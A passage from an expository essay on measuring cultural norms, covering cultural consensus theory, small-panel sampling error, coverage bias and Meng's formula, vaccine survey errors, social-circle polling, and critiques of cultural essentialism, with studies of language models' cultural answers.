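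The Guatemalan women's answers about hot and cold remedies also followed a pattern. The method found two groups, which gave similar answers for 13 of the diseases and different answers for the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for the rest, while the other did the opposite. The correlations between remedy and contagion in the two groups were 0.79 and −0.85.

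The opposite signs arise partly because these were the diseases on which the groups disagreed, but the method did not use the answers about contagion to form the groups. Membership was also related to the women's age and number of children. The sample had only 23 women, so the division needs confirmation in another sample. If the division is real, recording that "people here share no belief about hot and cold remedies" was as misleading as recording a single answer key would have been.

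In a third example, a minority knew more than the majority. Twenty-one managers in a company had each described who went to whom for advice throughout the firm. About two-thirds of them thought that people sought advice from a few senior managers. The remaining third, mostly managers at the centre of the network, thought that advice was spread much more evenly. Mueller and Veinott compared both views with what managers said about their own relationships and found the minority's fairly accurate. Scoring everyone against a single answer key would have treated the majority's mistake as correct and given the best-informed managers lower scores for disagreeing.

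Gürkan and Suchow (2023) likewise allow for several "ground truths" when parts of a group hold incompatible views. They also object that the original theory can't generalise from one question to a very similar one, which makes it impractical for large modern datasets. Such extensions are better suited than the original theory to norms that divide a country by age, religion or region, but they undermine the case for very small panels. Nine informants may be enough to recover a single answer key. But if a third of the population has a different key, about one in forty random panels of nine will include nobody who holds it. A typical panel will include three people who do, and they will be hard to tell apart from careless members of the majority.

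### Treating language models as members of a culture

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. They chose five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with high diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). For each country, they prompted ten language models, the newest about a year old, to answer as people there would, using six versions of the prompt. They then combined the models' answers with the human respondents' answers and calculated competence scores for both models and people on each of 12 subjects separately.

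Models scored higher than people on some subjects, but people scored higher on happiness, migration, political participation, social trust and social norms. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading a high score as better cultural knowledge, since it measures closeness to the majority's pattern of answers.

The warning applies equally to the people. In the 1986 theory, a student who thinks Burton played Spartacus is wrong. But the survey asks people about their own attitudes and circumstances, and a Greek who reports being unhappy when most Greeks report being happy isn't mistaken about Greece. Strimling and colleagues' comparison of people with models had a similar flaw because it counted every departure from the average as an error. Romney and colleagues had themselves ruled out "idiosyncratic preferences" and said that data on preferences would need a different kind of model.

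The comparison is more informative about how uniform the models are. Pothugunta and Lalor also worked out separate answer keys for the people and the models, and measured how strongly the members of each group agreed with one another. On religious values, the two keys matched on every question in the more diverse countries and on 80 per cent in the less diverse ones, but the models agreed with one another more strongly than the people did, which the researchers call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models again agreed more strongly than the people, but their key matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models agreed much less than the people did.

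A builder who replaced human respondents with such models could therefore get a high-confidence answer key that was wrong, or one that was right about the majority but left out the dissenters. Some of the models' agreement was to be expected, though, because five of the ten belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and each model answered six times, so the sixty sets of answers were far from independent.

Pothugunta and Lalor also calculated the scores differently from the 1986 paper. Weller's later guide, *Cultural consensus theory* (2007), distinguishes the formal model, which handles only categorical answers such as true or false, from an informal version with fewer assumptions. As in the informal version, they correlated respondents with one another and used a weighted average of their answers. Their published formula for competence also takes the absolute value of each respondent's value on the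 first factor, which removes any minus sign.

The minus signs had revealed the disagreement over hot and cold remedies and the division in the Senate. Without them, a person who consistently gives the opposite of the majority's answers can receive a high competence score, and her answers then count extra in the country's answer key. This makes little difference where nearly everyone leans the same way. In a country split into two camps, both could look highly competent, and the answer key could be an average that neither camp holds.

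## What a handful of people can show about a population

If a whole group shares one answer to a question, consensus theory can identify that answer with near-certainty from five matching responses. A pollster would treat the same five responses as a small sample of opinion, because she wants to know how many people hold a view and expects honest people to differ.

### Five people picked at random

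Suppose that 60 per cent of people in the invented country think a guest ought to refuse the first offer of food. A researcher picks five people at random, asks each in private for their own view, and records the majority's answer as the country's. If p is the prevalence, the share of the population who hold the view, the chance that exactly k out of n people say yes is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

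where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. For five people and a prevalence of 0.6, there is a 1.0 per cent chance that nobody says yes, a 7.7 per cent chance that one person does and a 23.0 per cent chance that two do. Together that makes 31.7 per cent, so nearly one panel in three would record the minority's view as the country's.

If all five say yes, the researcher can calculate how low the prevalence, p, could plausibly be. An exact 95 per cent interval conventionally ends where the chance of the result falls to 2.5 per cent, and solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of about 48 per cent. Five yeses are therefore fair evidence that the view is common, but they don't rule out an evenly divided country. If she asked only two people and both said yes, solving p² = 0.025 would give a lower limit of 16 per cent. Two annotators who agree on ten norms don't raise that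 limit for any of them, because each norm has its own prevalence.

| People asked | Chance of a wrong majority if 60% hold the view | Lowest prevalence compatible with a unanimous yes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 29% |
| 5 | 32% | 48% |
| 9 | 27% | 66% |
| 25 | 15% | 86% |

A researcher who wants to know the prevalence to within a margin of e, with 95 per cent confidence, needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

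people. She doesn't know p in advance, so she uses 0.5, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of five percentage points, that is 385 people. The number is nearly the same for a small country as for a large one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

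### One shared answer or many views

Romney and colleagues consider two informants with assumed competences of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two agree, the probability that they are right is 93 per cent. A pollster with two matching answers could conclude only that the prevalence of that answer in the population is probably above 16 per cent.

The two calculations answer different questions, because consensus theory assumes there is a correct answer to find and a pollster does not. Someone who says a guest may accept at once belongs to the 40 per cent whom the pollster is trying to count, and she isn't mistaken about her own attitude.

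In consensus theory, five matching answers gave a probability of 0.9998 because each informant was right 85 per cent of the time. The probability is lower if 0.85 is replaced with 0.6. Suppose the researcher knows that opinion is split 60 to 40 but not which side is larger. If five people give the same answer, the probability that they come from the larger side is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 88 per cent. She can't learn the size of the majority from this calculation, because she had to know it to do the calculation.

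A full consensus analysis would give some warning. If opinion on every question divides 60 to 40, and people's answers to different questions are unrelated, two random people will match 52 per cent of the time. Correcting for guessing reduces this to 0.04, which implies an average competence of 0.2, far below the 0.5 at which Romney and colleagues become doubtful. But the researcher needs many questions and several informants to see this, because five yeses to a single question look the same under either model.

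The choice of model depends on the claim. People usually agree on what a rule requires, because they teach it to children and correct those who get it wrong. For example, they agree on how many times a guest should refuse, or which words make a refusal polite rather than insulting. A few knowledgeable people can settle such questions, even if they dislike the rule.

Claims about practice, personal attitudes and, less obviously, expectations are all claims about how common something is in a population. Each person can report what she thinks her neighbours do or approve of, but a researcher has to count people to find out whether most of them share that expectation. Showing that a social norm exists in Bicchieri's sense takes both kinds of evidence. Five good informants may be able to state the rule, but the definition also requires that a large enough part of the population is willing to follow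 it if others do.

A small change in a question's wording can change which model applies. People asked "What does a polite guest do here?" are being asked to report the rule, while people asked "Should a guest refuse?" may give their own opinion. If a dataset stores the answers to both as "the norm", its users can't tell which calculation applies.

### People whom nobody could have picked

Everything so far concerns chance error, which depends on who happens to be selected and shrinks as the sample grows. Coverage bias is error that arises when some members of the population could not have been selected, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

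Suppose that half the people in the invented country are online, and 45 per cent of them think a guest should refuse. Among the other half, 75 per cent think so, which gives 60 per cent overall. A researcher who recruits five random people online has a 41 per cent chance of getting the right majority. If she spends more and recruits 1,001 people online, her chance falls below one in a thousand, even though her margin of error is small.

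Probability sampling prevents this by giving every member of the population a known chance of selection above zero. It requires a sampling frame, a list or map from which the researcher draws names or addresses. Even then, some people she selects will refuse to take part, and they may differ from those who agree.

Quotas are a cheaper method, in which the researcher decides in advance how many women, young people or villagers to recruit, so that the sample resembles the country in those respects. But within each category she takes whoever is available. If she needs three women over sixty, she will take the three who are easiest to find, and they may well be women who use the internet and speak English.

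Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample afterwards by weighting people's answers. If people with little schooling make up 39 per cent of the population but 14 per cent of the sample, each of their answers counts about 2.8 times. This works if the people who took part think like those in the same category who did not. It also makes the estimate less stable, because a few people have a large influence on it. Weighting does not work for a panel of five, because a single older villager might have to represent a third of the country, and a group with no member on the panel has no answers to weight.

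### Meng's formula

Meng worked out how selection affects the error in a sample of any size, random or not. Give everyone in a population of N people two numbers. Y is the person's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. R is 1 if the dataset includes the person and 0 if it doesn't. If the dataset includes n people, the share f = n/N have an R of 1, and some algebra gives

sample average − population average = Cov(R, Y) / f

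The covariance Cov(R, Y) is positive if people who say yes are more likely to be in the dataset. It equals the correlation between R and Y, which Meng writes as ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of R and Y. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this, and writing σ for the standard deviation of Y, gives

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The square root depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample, and σ depends on how divided the population is. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and one person would be enough to show what the population thinks.

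The formula holds however the sample was chosen, as long as the recorded answers are true. Random sampling keeps ρ at about 1/√N, which is tiny in a large country and cancels the effect of the population's size. Without random sampling, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows, so a dataset of a given size becomes less accurate the larger the country it is meant to describe.

Meng used a survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and having that support recorded. Even a correlation this small would make answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

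### The vaccine surveys

To calculate ρ, a researcher needs to know the true figure for the population. That figure is rarely available, but it was for COVID-19 vaccination, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. The Delphi-Facebook survey recruited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 per round. By May 2021, Delphi-Facebook overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The third survey, run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios, collected only about 1,000 responses per round. It was off by 4 points in mid-May, and its 95 per cent intervals contained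 the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

With about 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square-root term in Meng's formula is about 32, and σ for a yes-or-no question is at most 0.5. An error of 0.17 then requires a correlation of only about 0.011. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was worth a random sample of fewer than ten people. As a rough check, a random sample of nine has a standard error of 0.5/√9, or 17 percentage points.

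The surveys differed in whom they could reach and how they corrected for those they missed. In March 2021, people with no more than a high-school education made up 39 per cent of adults but only 21 per cent of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, because the weights did not cover education. These people were less likely to have been vaccinated. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still far from the true figure. It could contact only the households for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81 per cent of the total. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home.

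*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects to judging a survey by a single number, the data defect correlation. It argues that this number leaves out errors other than sampling bias and is little help in judging whether a survey is good for tracking trends. The first point matters for surveys of norms, because people may hide what they think. The evidence on the second is mixed. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the trend in vaccination. But its ranking of the states, which hardly matched the official one in March, matched it fairly well by May. A biased sample may therefore still be useful for comparisons, which the survey's makers said was its intended use.

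Such errors were common elsewhere. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine differed significantly from those figures, and the median error was 9.8 points.

### Reaching people online outside rich countries

The errors were larger in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys with the government's vaccination records from May to September 2021. The international counterpart of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 Indian respondents a week, overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A designed survey by the polling company CVoter, with a median of 2,700, overestimated it by 14 points.

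This evidence is only indirect for AI datasets. Vaccination isn't a norm, and Facebook users aren't the same people who sign up for paid tasks on a site like Prolific, where Yerukola and colleagues recruited their annotators. But recruits to such a site also have to be online, to have heard of it and often to read English, so in most poorer countries they are probably a narrower group than Facebook users. Their views on table manners may match everyone else's, but schooling and city life are more likely to affect their views on the authority of husbands or the proper age to marry. And since no government keeps a record of what people think about such things, a dataset's makers have no equivalent of the vaccine count that would let them discover a 37-point error.

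### Annotators who know one another

Researchers often find their second annotator through the first, or recruit several at one university. People in the same network tend to resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. If r is the correlation between the answers of any two members of the network, n people carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, five people are worth 5/2.2, or about 2.3.

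In the country where 60 per cent hold the guest norm, a correlation of 0.3, which is not extreme, means that if one member of the network says yes, the next has a 72 per cent chance of also saying yes. Adding more friends hardly helps, because the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, which here is about 3.3, so a hundred people from this network would tell the researcher less about the country than four people chosen from it at random.

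### Asking people about their friends

People know things about those around them, so a researcher can try asking each respondent about several others. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) tested this idea before the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. They asked respondents to think of friends, family, colleagues and other adult acquaintances they had recently been in contact with. Respondents estimated what percentage of these people would vote, and what percentage of the voters would choose each candidate. Respondents also answered a standard question about their own intentions.

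In France, the social-circle question predicted the result better on every measure than the question about people's own voting intentions. In the United States, it predicted the full distribution of votes better but the gap between Hillary Clinton and Trump worse. It did well with small samples. In one poll with about 44 people per state, it picked the winner in 77 per cent of states, compared with 61 per cent for the own-intention question. In another, with about 27 per state, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent.

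Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *On the Robustness of Social-Circle Surveys*, attributes the improvement to an "implicit super sample", because each respondent also provides information about friends the pollster never contacted. The gain is limited. In one of the American polls, the standard error for Clinton's share fell from 1.22 to 0.78 points, about what a sample two and a half times as large would achieve. At that rate, asking five people about their friends would give about as precise an estimate as asking twelve people about themselves.

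The method has a good record in elections. In *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (2022), Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues found that the social-circle question had smaller average errors than the question about people's own intentions in the Netherlands (1.26 points per party against 1.45) and Sweden (1.41 against 2.20). But it greatly overestimated the Dutch Labour Party, predicting 14.0 per cent of the vote, while people's own intentions predicted 10.2 per cent and the party won 5.7. According to CSH's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), a report from the research institute where Galesic works, the social-circle question has now predicted eight elections more accurately than the standard question.

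Those comparisons used national samples designed to be representative. Galesic and colleagues warn that a biased sample will probably produce biased reports about friends. But in Ahlstrom-Vij's simulations, the social-circle question remained more accurate even when supporters and opponents of a policy were not equally likely to be selected, when people mostly projected their own views on to their friends, and when they had few friends who disagreed. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025), however, uses a model in which polarised networks can make the method perform worse relative to a standard poll. Five students at one university will mostly describe other students when asked about their friends.

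In *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes how this method failed in the 2022 American congressional elections. When Marist College pollsters asked people how they would vote, the parties were about even. When the pollsters asked how people's friends, family and coworkers would vote, Republicans led by 12 points among registered voters and 16 among those certain to vote. Gelman suggests that Republicans may have been more open about their politics or had more family and friends. Someone with many friends appears in many people's answers, so the method can count sociable people more than once and miss solitary ones.

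The first explanation is more worrying for norms. The method works only if people know what their friends think, and friends are more likely to discuss an election than a view they fear others will condemn. The Saudi men in the Riyadh hotel underestimated support for women working even though they knew many of the others in the room, so averaging their own answers was far more accurate than asking them about one another.

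### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority can also be wrong about a question that has a correct answer, as most of the Irvine students were about the star of *Spartacus*. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method for such cases. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

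Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them realise others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a large share of yeses. The actual share is smaller than predicted, which makes the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

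Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two worlds. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent if it were. People know these two figures but aren't sure which world they live in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 per cent will say yes. In the actual world only 60 per cent do, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would say yes, and "yes" would be surprisingly popular.

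They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split roughly evenly, which gave the method little information to add to a majority vote.

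The method could correct a mistaken belief about a norm if some people know better. Suppose researchers ask men in Riyadh whether most men in their neighbourhood support women's right to work, and 40 per cent say yes. If the men had predicted on average that only 25 per cent would say yes, the method would choose "yes", the correct answer. The men who discuss the subject with friends might supply both the correct answers and the low predictions. But if nobody discusses it, everyone may say no and expect everyone else to do the same. Prelec and colleagues accept that their method is limited by what the respondents know, and in this case none of them knows what most men think.

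Using the surprisingly popular method for personal attitudes would be a mistake. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in the invented country think a guest ought to refuse, but they predict on average that 75 per cent will say so. The surprisingly popular answer is then that a guest may accept at once, and a researcher who recorded it as the country's attitude would be reporting the minority's view. Small panels are also a problem. Prelec and colleagues' simulations gave good though imperfect results with small samples, but in a panel of five each answer moves the actual share by 20 percentage points. In the Riyadh example, two yeses out of five would make "yes" the surprisingly popular answer and one would make it "no", so the result could depend on which men happened to be interviewed.

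## Disagreement within cultures and the critique of essentialism

Pollsters who count opinions and ethnographers who ask for the rule both start with a group that someone has already named, such as Indians, the Omaha or young men in Riyadh. Since the 1980s, anthropologists, philosophers and political theorists have argued that naming the group introduces errors that no sample can correct. They object to cultural essentialism, the habit of treating a culture as a bounded, uniform whole defined by fixed traits. If they are right, even a perfectly informed member could not certify "the culture's norm", because there would be no such norm.

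### The package picture

The philosopher Uma Narayan developed one of the best-known versions of this criticism. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), she argued that feminists had learned that statements about "all women" often described only privileged women, but that many who then tried to respect cultural differences repeated the mistake on a smaller scale, with statements about "Indian women", "Muslim women" or "Western culture". She found the same mistake in some forms of cultural relativism, because telling outsiders to respect a culture's values assumes that its members share one set.

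In *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures* (2000), Uma Narayan criticizes the "package picture", the assumption that cultures are like wrapped parcels, each sealed off from the others and holding its own distinctive contents. She argues that people draw the boundaries between cultures. Ways of life differ between villages as well as between continents, and these differences don't determine where one culture ends and another begins. Migration makes the boundaries even harder to draw. Gupta and Ferguson (1992) point out in *Beyond Culture* that Khmer refugees take "Khmer culture" with them to the United States, so a culture can't simply be whatever people do in a certain place.

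People also choose which practices and values represent a culture. Uma Narayan's main example is sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Most Hindu communities did not practise it, yet under British rule both its opponents and its defenders came to treat it as a symbol of Indian tradition. People who call equality and liberty Western values are selective too, because they leave out slavery and colonial rule.

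She argues that such choices tend to serve the people who make them. Those with power in a group accept some changes as compatible with its culture and denounce others as betrayals of it. For example, a man may wear a suit and work for a bank without seeing either as a threat to tradition, but invoke tradition to object when his daughter wants to choose her own husband.

Anthropologists had their own worries about the word "culture". Lila Abu-Lughod's *Writing Against Culture* (1991) responded to *Writing Culture*, a 1986 collection that criticised how anthropologists write. The collection had left out feminists and people she calls "halfies", whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, education abroad or parentage. A halfie can't easily write as if her readers and the people she studies were two separate peoples. Abu-Lughod argued that ethnographers' generalisations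 make people seem more alike, more consistent and less changeable than they are. She would describe how a particular man and his three wives, whom she had known for years in a Bedouin community in Egypt, lived with one another, rather than report that a people is polygynous.

Under her remedy, a reader follows one household closely and learns what polygyny can be like, including the quarrels and doubts that a general statement would omit. The drawback is that the reader doesn't learn how many other households resemble it.

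In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), the political theorist Seyla Benhabib suggested that cultures look more unified from outside because members know their traditions through competing stories, while rulers and researchers seek one coherent account, often with the help of local elites. She rejected the assumption that anyone can give an uncontroversial description of a group's culture, and denied that cultures are "meaningfully discrete wholes", a phrase that Patten (2011) quotes in *Rethinking Culture*.

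### The critique as an argument

Applied to the certification of norms, the critics' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People decide where one culture ends and another begins, and the differences between ways of life don't settle the matter for them.
2. Inside any such boundary, people differ in what they do and believe, and they share much of it with people outside.
3. So anyone who names a culture's norms has to select them from a larger and less consistent set.
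4. The people whose selections prevail usually have power in the group or over it, and benefit from the result.
5. So the statement "this culture has this norm" reports a selection by some people, not a fact about the whole group.

A chief who benefits from a rule may still state it correctly, so the point about interests can't establish the conclusion, though it does give a researcher a reason to check with people who don't benefit. Who drew the boundary also doesn't matter much if nearly everyone inside it follows the rule. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much people inside the boundary differ.

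Patten wants to defend the idea of distinct cultures, but he thinks the critics are right about this. He finds hardly any belief that every member of a large group holds and no outsider does, which is a problem for the common view that members of a culture share a framework of beliefs and values. Requiring members to hold only most of the beliefs on a list, such as fifteen out of twenty, would not solve the problem, because a high threshold would exclude many people whom everyone counts as members, and a low one would admit outsiders.

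He also considers the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's view that culture consists of public meanings rather than private beliefs. A wink has a meaning in a given setting regardless of what the winker thinks. But people dispute public meanings too. In the invented country, some hosts might take a refusal of food as modesty and others as coldness. If every such dispute marks a boundary between cultures, the country contains hundreds of cultures. If one culture can include both meanings, public meanings can't be used to tell where that culture ends.

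### Variation between and within countries

Researchers can test the premise that cultures vary internally by separating the variation in people's answers into differences between country averages and differences among people in the same country. Much of this work uses a scheme that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, based on surveys of IBM staff from 1967 to 1973. He scored values on four scales: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, preference for competition and success over care and quality of life, and unease about uncertainty.

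*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's scheme or a close relative. Depending on the scale, only 16 to 21 per cent of the variation lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. Each data point was the average of a whole sample, not one person's answer, so the within-country figure measures how far samples from the same country differ, such as Brazilian students and Brazilian managers.

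Averaging hides the differences between people in the same sample, so nationality should explain even less about individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) reports that Hofstede put nationality's share of the variation between individuals at 4.2 per cent, and that a later recalculation of his data gave about 2 to 4 per cent. These figures may be somewhat too low, since careless answers and vague questions add to the apparent differences within a country.

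Other ways of dividing people often worked better than country. Taras and colleagues sorted occupations into just seven categories, which separated the samples better than country did on individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They did less well on competition, where occupation explained 12.8 per cent of the variation and country explained 18.5. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They don't extend this to language, food or traditions, for which they think country may be a better guide.

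A small share of the variation can still reflect a substantial difference. Suppose 70 per cent of people in one country think a guest ought to refuse the first offer of food, and 50 per cent think so in another country of the same size. Over both countries the figure is 60 per cent. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01, and nationality's share is

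0.01 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2 per cent

That is the share Hofstede reported, yet any competent poll would detect a gap of 20 percentage points. A person's nationality would still be a poor guide to her opinion.

A large share of variation within countries doesn't show that compatriots disagree much either, because the share measures how distinctive countries are. If 95 per cent of people in both countries thought a guest ought to refuse, all the variation would lie within countries, even though nearly everyone agreed.

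In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared people's values within and between countries. They used surveys of about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of about 42,000 people in 19 European countries and about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and relations with others. Only conformity values, which concern self-restraint and meeting other people's expectations, varied as one would expect if each country had its own shared outlook.

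These results are stronger evidence that members share a great deal with outsiders than that members disagree among themselves. The surveys also measured personal attitudes, not what people believe others expect of them. Two sisters may disagree about how much obedience matters and still agree on what their mother-in-law expects of them.

### Customs in five regions of India

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) examines differences in customs, rather than values, within one country. The researchers used Prolific to recruit five people from each of five Indian regions (North, South, East, West and Central), all of whom had lived in their region for most of their lives. They chose eight everyday subjects from a standard anthropological classification, had GPT-4 draft questions modelled on examples they had written, and reviewed the drafts by hand. All 25 participants answered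 all 611 questions in their own words. One question asked which gift people most commonly give to new parents.

A region had an answer if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent replies. GPT-4o first compared the replies, and two people checked every decision. All five regions had an answer in 132 cases, and they shared the same answer in 52 of those (39.4 per cent).

Agreement depended heavily on the subject:

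| Subject | Questions on which all five regions agreed |
|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 22.6% |
| Education | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 13.6% |
| Communication | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 10.5% |
| Finance | 7.5% |
| Food | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 1.8% |

These percentages are lower than 39.4 because they have a different base. They appear to be shares of all 515 questions on which at least one region had an answer, so the figure for festivals represents 2 questions out of 109.

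Five people are a very small sample of a region of hundreds of millions, but chance can't easily explain the result. Suppose the regions were identical, and on every question 80 per cent of people gave one answer and 20 per cent gave another. All five panels would then reach an answer on about 23 per cent of the questions, close to the actual 132 out of 611. But they would reach the same answer on about 96 per cent of those, whereas the actual figure was 39 per cent.

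Madhusudan and colleagues' strict definition of agreement explains part of the difference. They counted a disagreement when one region named silk as the auspicious fabric for celebrations and another named silk and cotton. For gifts to new parents, people in the North named jewellery and people in the South named bangles, which are jewellery. Other answers clearly differed. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, while people in Central India named kite flying.

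Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is regional, not national. Their data also show that even a region is often too large a unit. If people in a region shared the same customs, its five participants should usually have agreed, but on average they agreed enough to establish a regional answer to only 53 per cent of the 611 questions. The participants also used an online platform and probably knew English. The researchers acknowledge that rural people may have different customs, and that caste, religion and gender may divide people within a region.

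They also tested eight language models on 79 questions to which at least three regions had given different answers. Without naming a region, they asked each model to choose the Indian answer. The models chose Central India's answer 25 to 29 per cent of the time and the North's 22 to 26 per cent, compared with an expected rate of about 20 per cent for each region. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of Hindi text online and the influence of Hindi-language films. So a dominant group's customs can come to represent a whole country without anyone deciding that they should, a milder process than the self-interested selection Uma Narayan describes.

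### What disagreement can mean

When a region's five participants gave different replies, the dataset recorded "N/A". Such disagreement can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

| Meaning | What is happening | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | There is one rule, and some people don't know it | Those who gave the unusual answer have had less contact with the custom, change their answer when asked again, or accept correction |
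| Different subgroup norms | Parts of the population have different rules | Answers follow region, religion, age or class, and people within each part agree |
| One contested norm | People know the rule, but some reject it or dispute what it requires | People agree about what others expect of them, disagree about what is right, and argue about it |
| No norm | People do as they like | Nobody expects others to act in a certain way or reproaches those who don't |

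Suppose six of ten people in the invented country say a guest should refuse the first offer of food, and the other four say a guest may accept it. Any of the four situations could produce this count.

If the four people who accepted grew up abroad and say "oh, I didn't know that" when the others explain the custom, they were mistaken. If they are the only four northerners in the group of ten, the country probably has two customs. If the answers were assigned at random, all four acceptances would fall among the four northerners only once in 210 times. But a researcher who also tries dividing people by age, religion, schooling and income should expect some division to fit by chance, so she needs to check the pattern with new people or other questions.

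She can recognise a contested norm by asking each person what most hosts expect, and then whether hosts ought to expect it. If all ten say that hosts expect a refusal but four think the custom is silly, they agree on what the norm is, and four of them object to it. People who defend a custom often call its local critics ignorant or Westernised, and so treat a dispute as an error. Asking the critics to state the rule they reject will usually show whether they know it.

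The absence of a norm is the hardest to establish, because a researcher may have missed a pattern, as Romney and colleagues may have done with the Guatemalan women's answers about hot and cold remedies. The case that no norm exists would be stronger if nobody were surprised when a guest accepted an offer at once, and if guests didn't change their behavior when told what other people expect.

The Indian answers probably include several of these situations. Only participants in the North and the West reached an answer about how people traditionally extract oil from seeds at home, perhaps because few participants had seen it done. Those in the South and Central India reached no answer about how people signal without words that they are full, and there may be no usual signal there. Jallikattu is a regional custom but also a contested one, since animal-welfare campaigners have long tried to have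 it banned. Madhusudan and colleagues left out marriage, family and law, where people are more likely to dispute what the rules should be, so their results reveal more about regional variety than about conflict.

### Average differences between countries

Defenders of cross-cultural research accept that people within a country vary, but deny that this makes countries interchangeable. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a measure from population genetics that takes variation within countries into account. They treated survey questions like positions in a genome and answers like versions of a gene. Let H_T be the chance that two random people from the combined population of two countries give different answers, and H_g the average chance that two people from the same country do. The cultural distance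 between the countries is

(H_T − H_g) / H_T

The distance is 0 if the two countries' answers have the same distribution, and 1 if everyone in each country agrees but the countries disagree. In the example with 70 and 50 per cent, H_T is 0.48 and H_g is 0.46, so the distance is about 0.042, the same as nationality's share of the variance.

They applied the measure to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. The distance from the United States was 0.026 for Canada, 0.046 for Great Britain, 0.093 for India, 0.115 for Japan and 0.234 for Egypt. Every country was less than 0.3 from both the United States and China, so most of the variation lay within countries here too.

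The distances are small, but they are related to behaviour. United Nations diplomats in New York didn't have to pay their parking tickets, and those from countries culturally further from the United States tended to leave more unpaid (a correlation of 0.40). People in more distant countries also gave blood less often (−0.50). The countries also differ in wealth and much else, so these correlations don't show that values caused the behaviour. But they would be surprising if the average differences were meaningless.

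By the same measure, the critics' objection applies more strongly to some countries than to others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average distance of 0.11 between India's regions, 0.05 between China's and only 0.01 between those of the United States. India's regions were further from one another, on average, than India as a whole was from the United States. That comparison is imperfect, because combining the regions moves India's answers towards the middle and so closer to other countries'. Still, as far as regional differences are concerned, recording one answer for India is riskier than recording one for the United States.

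### Whether generalising is essentialist

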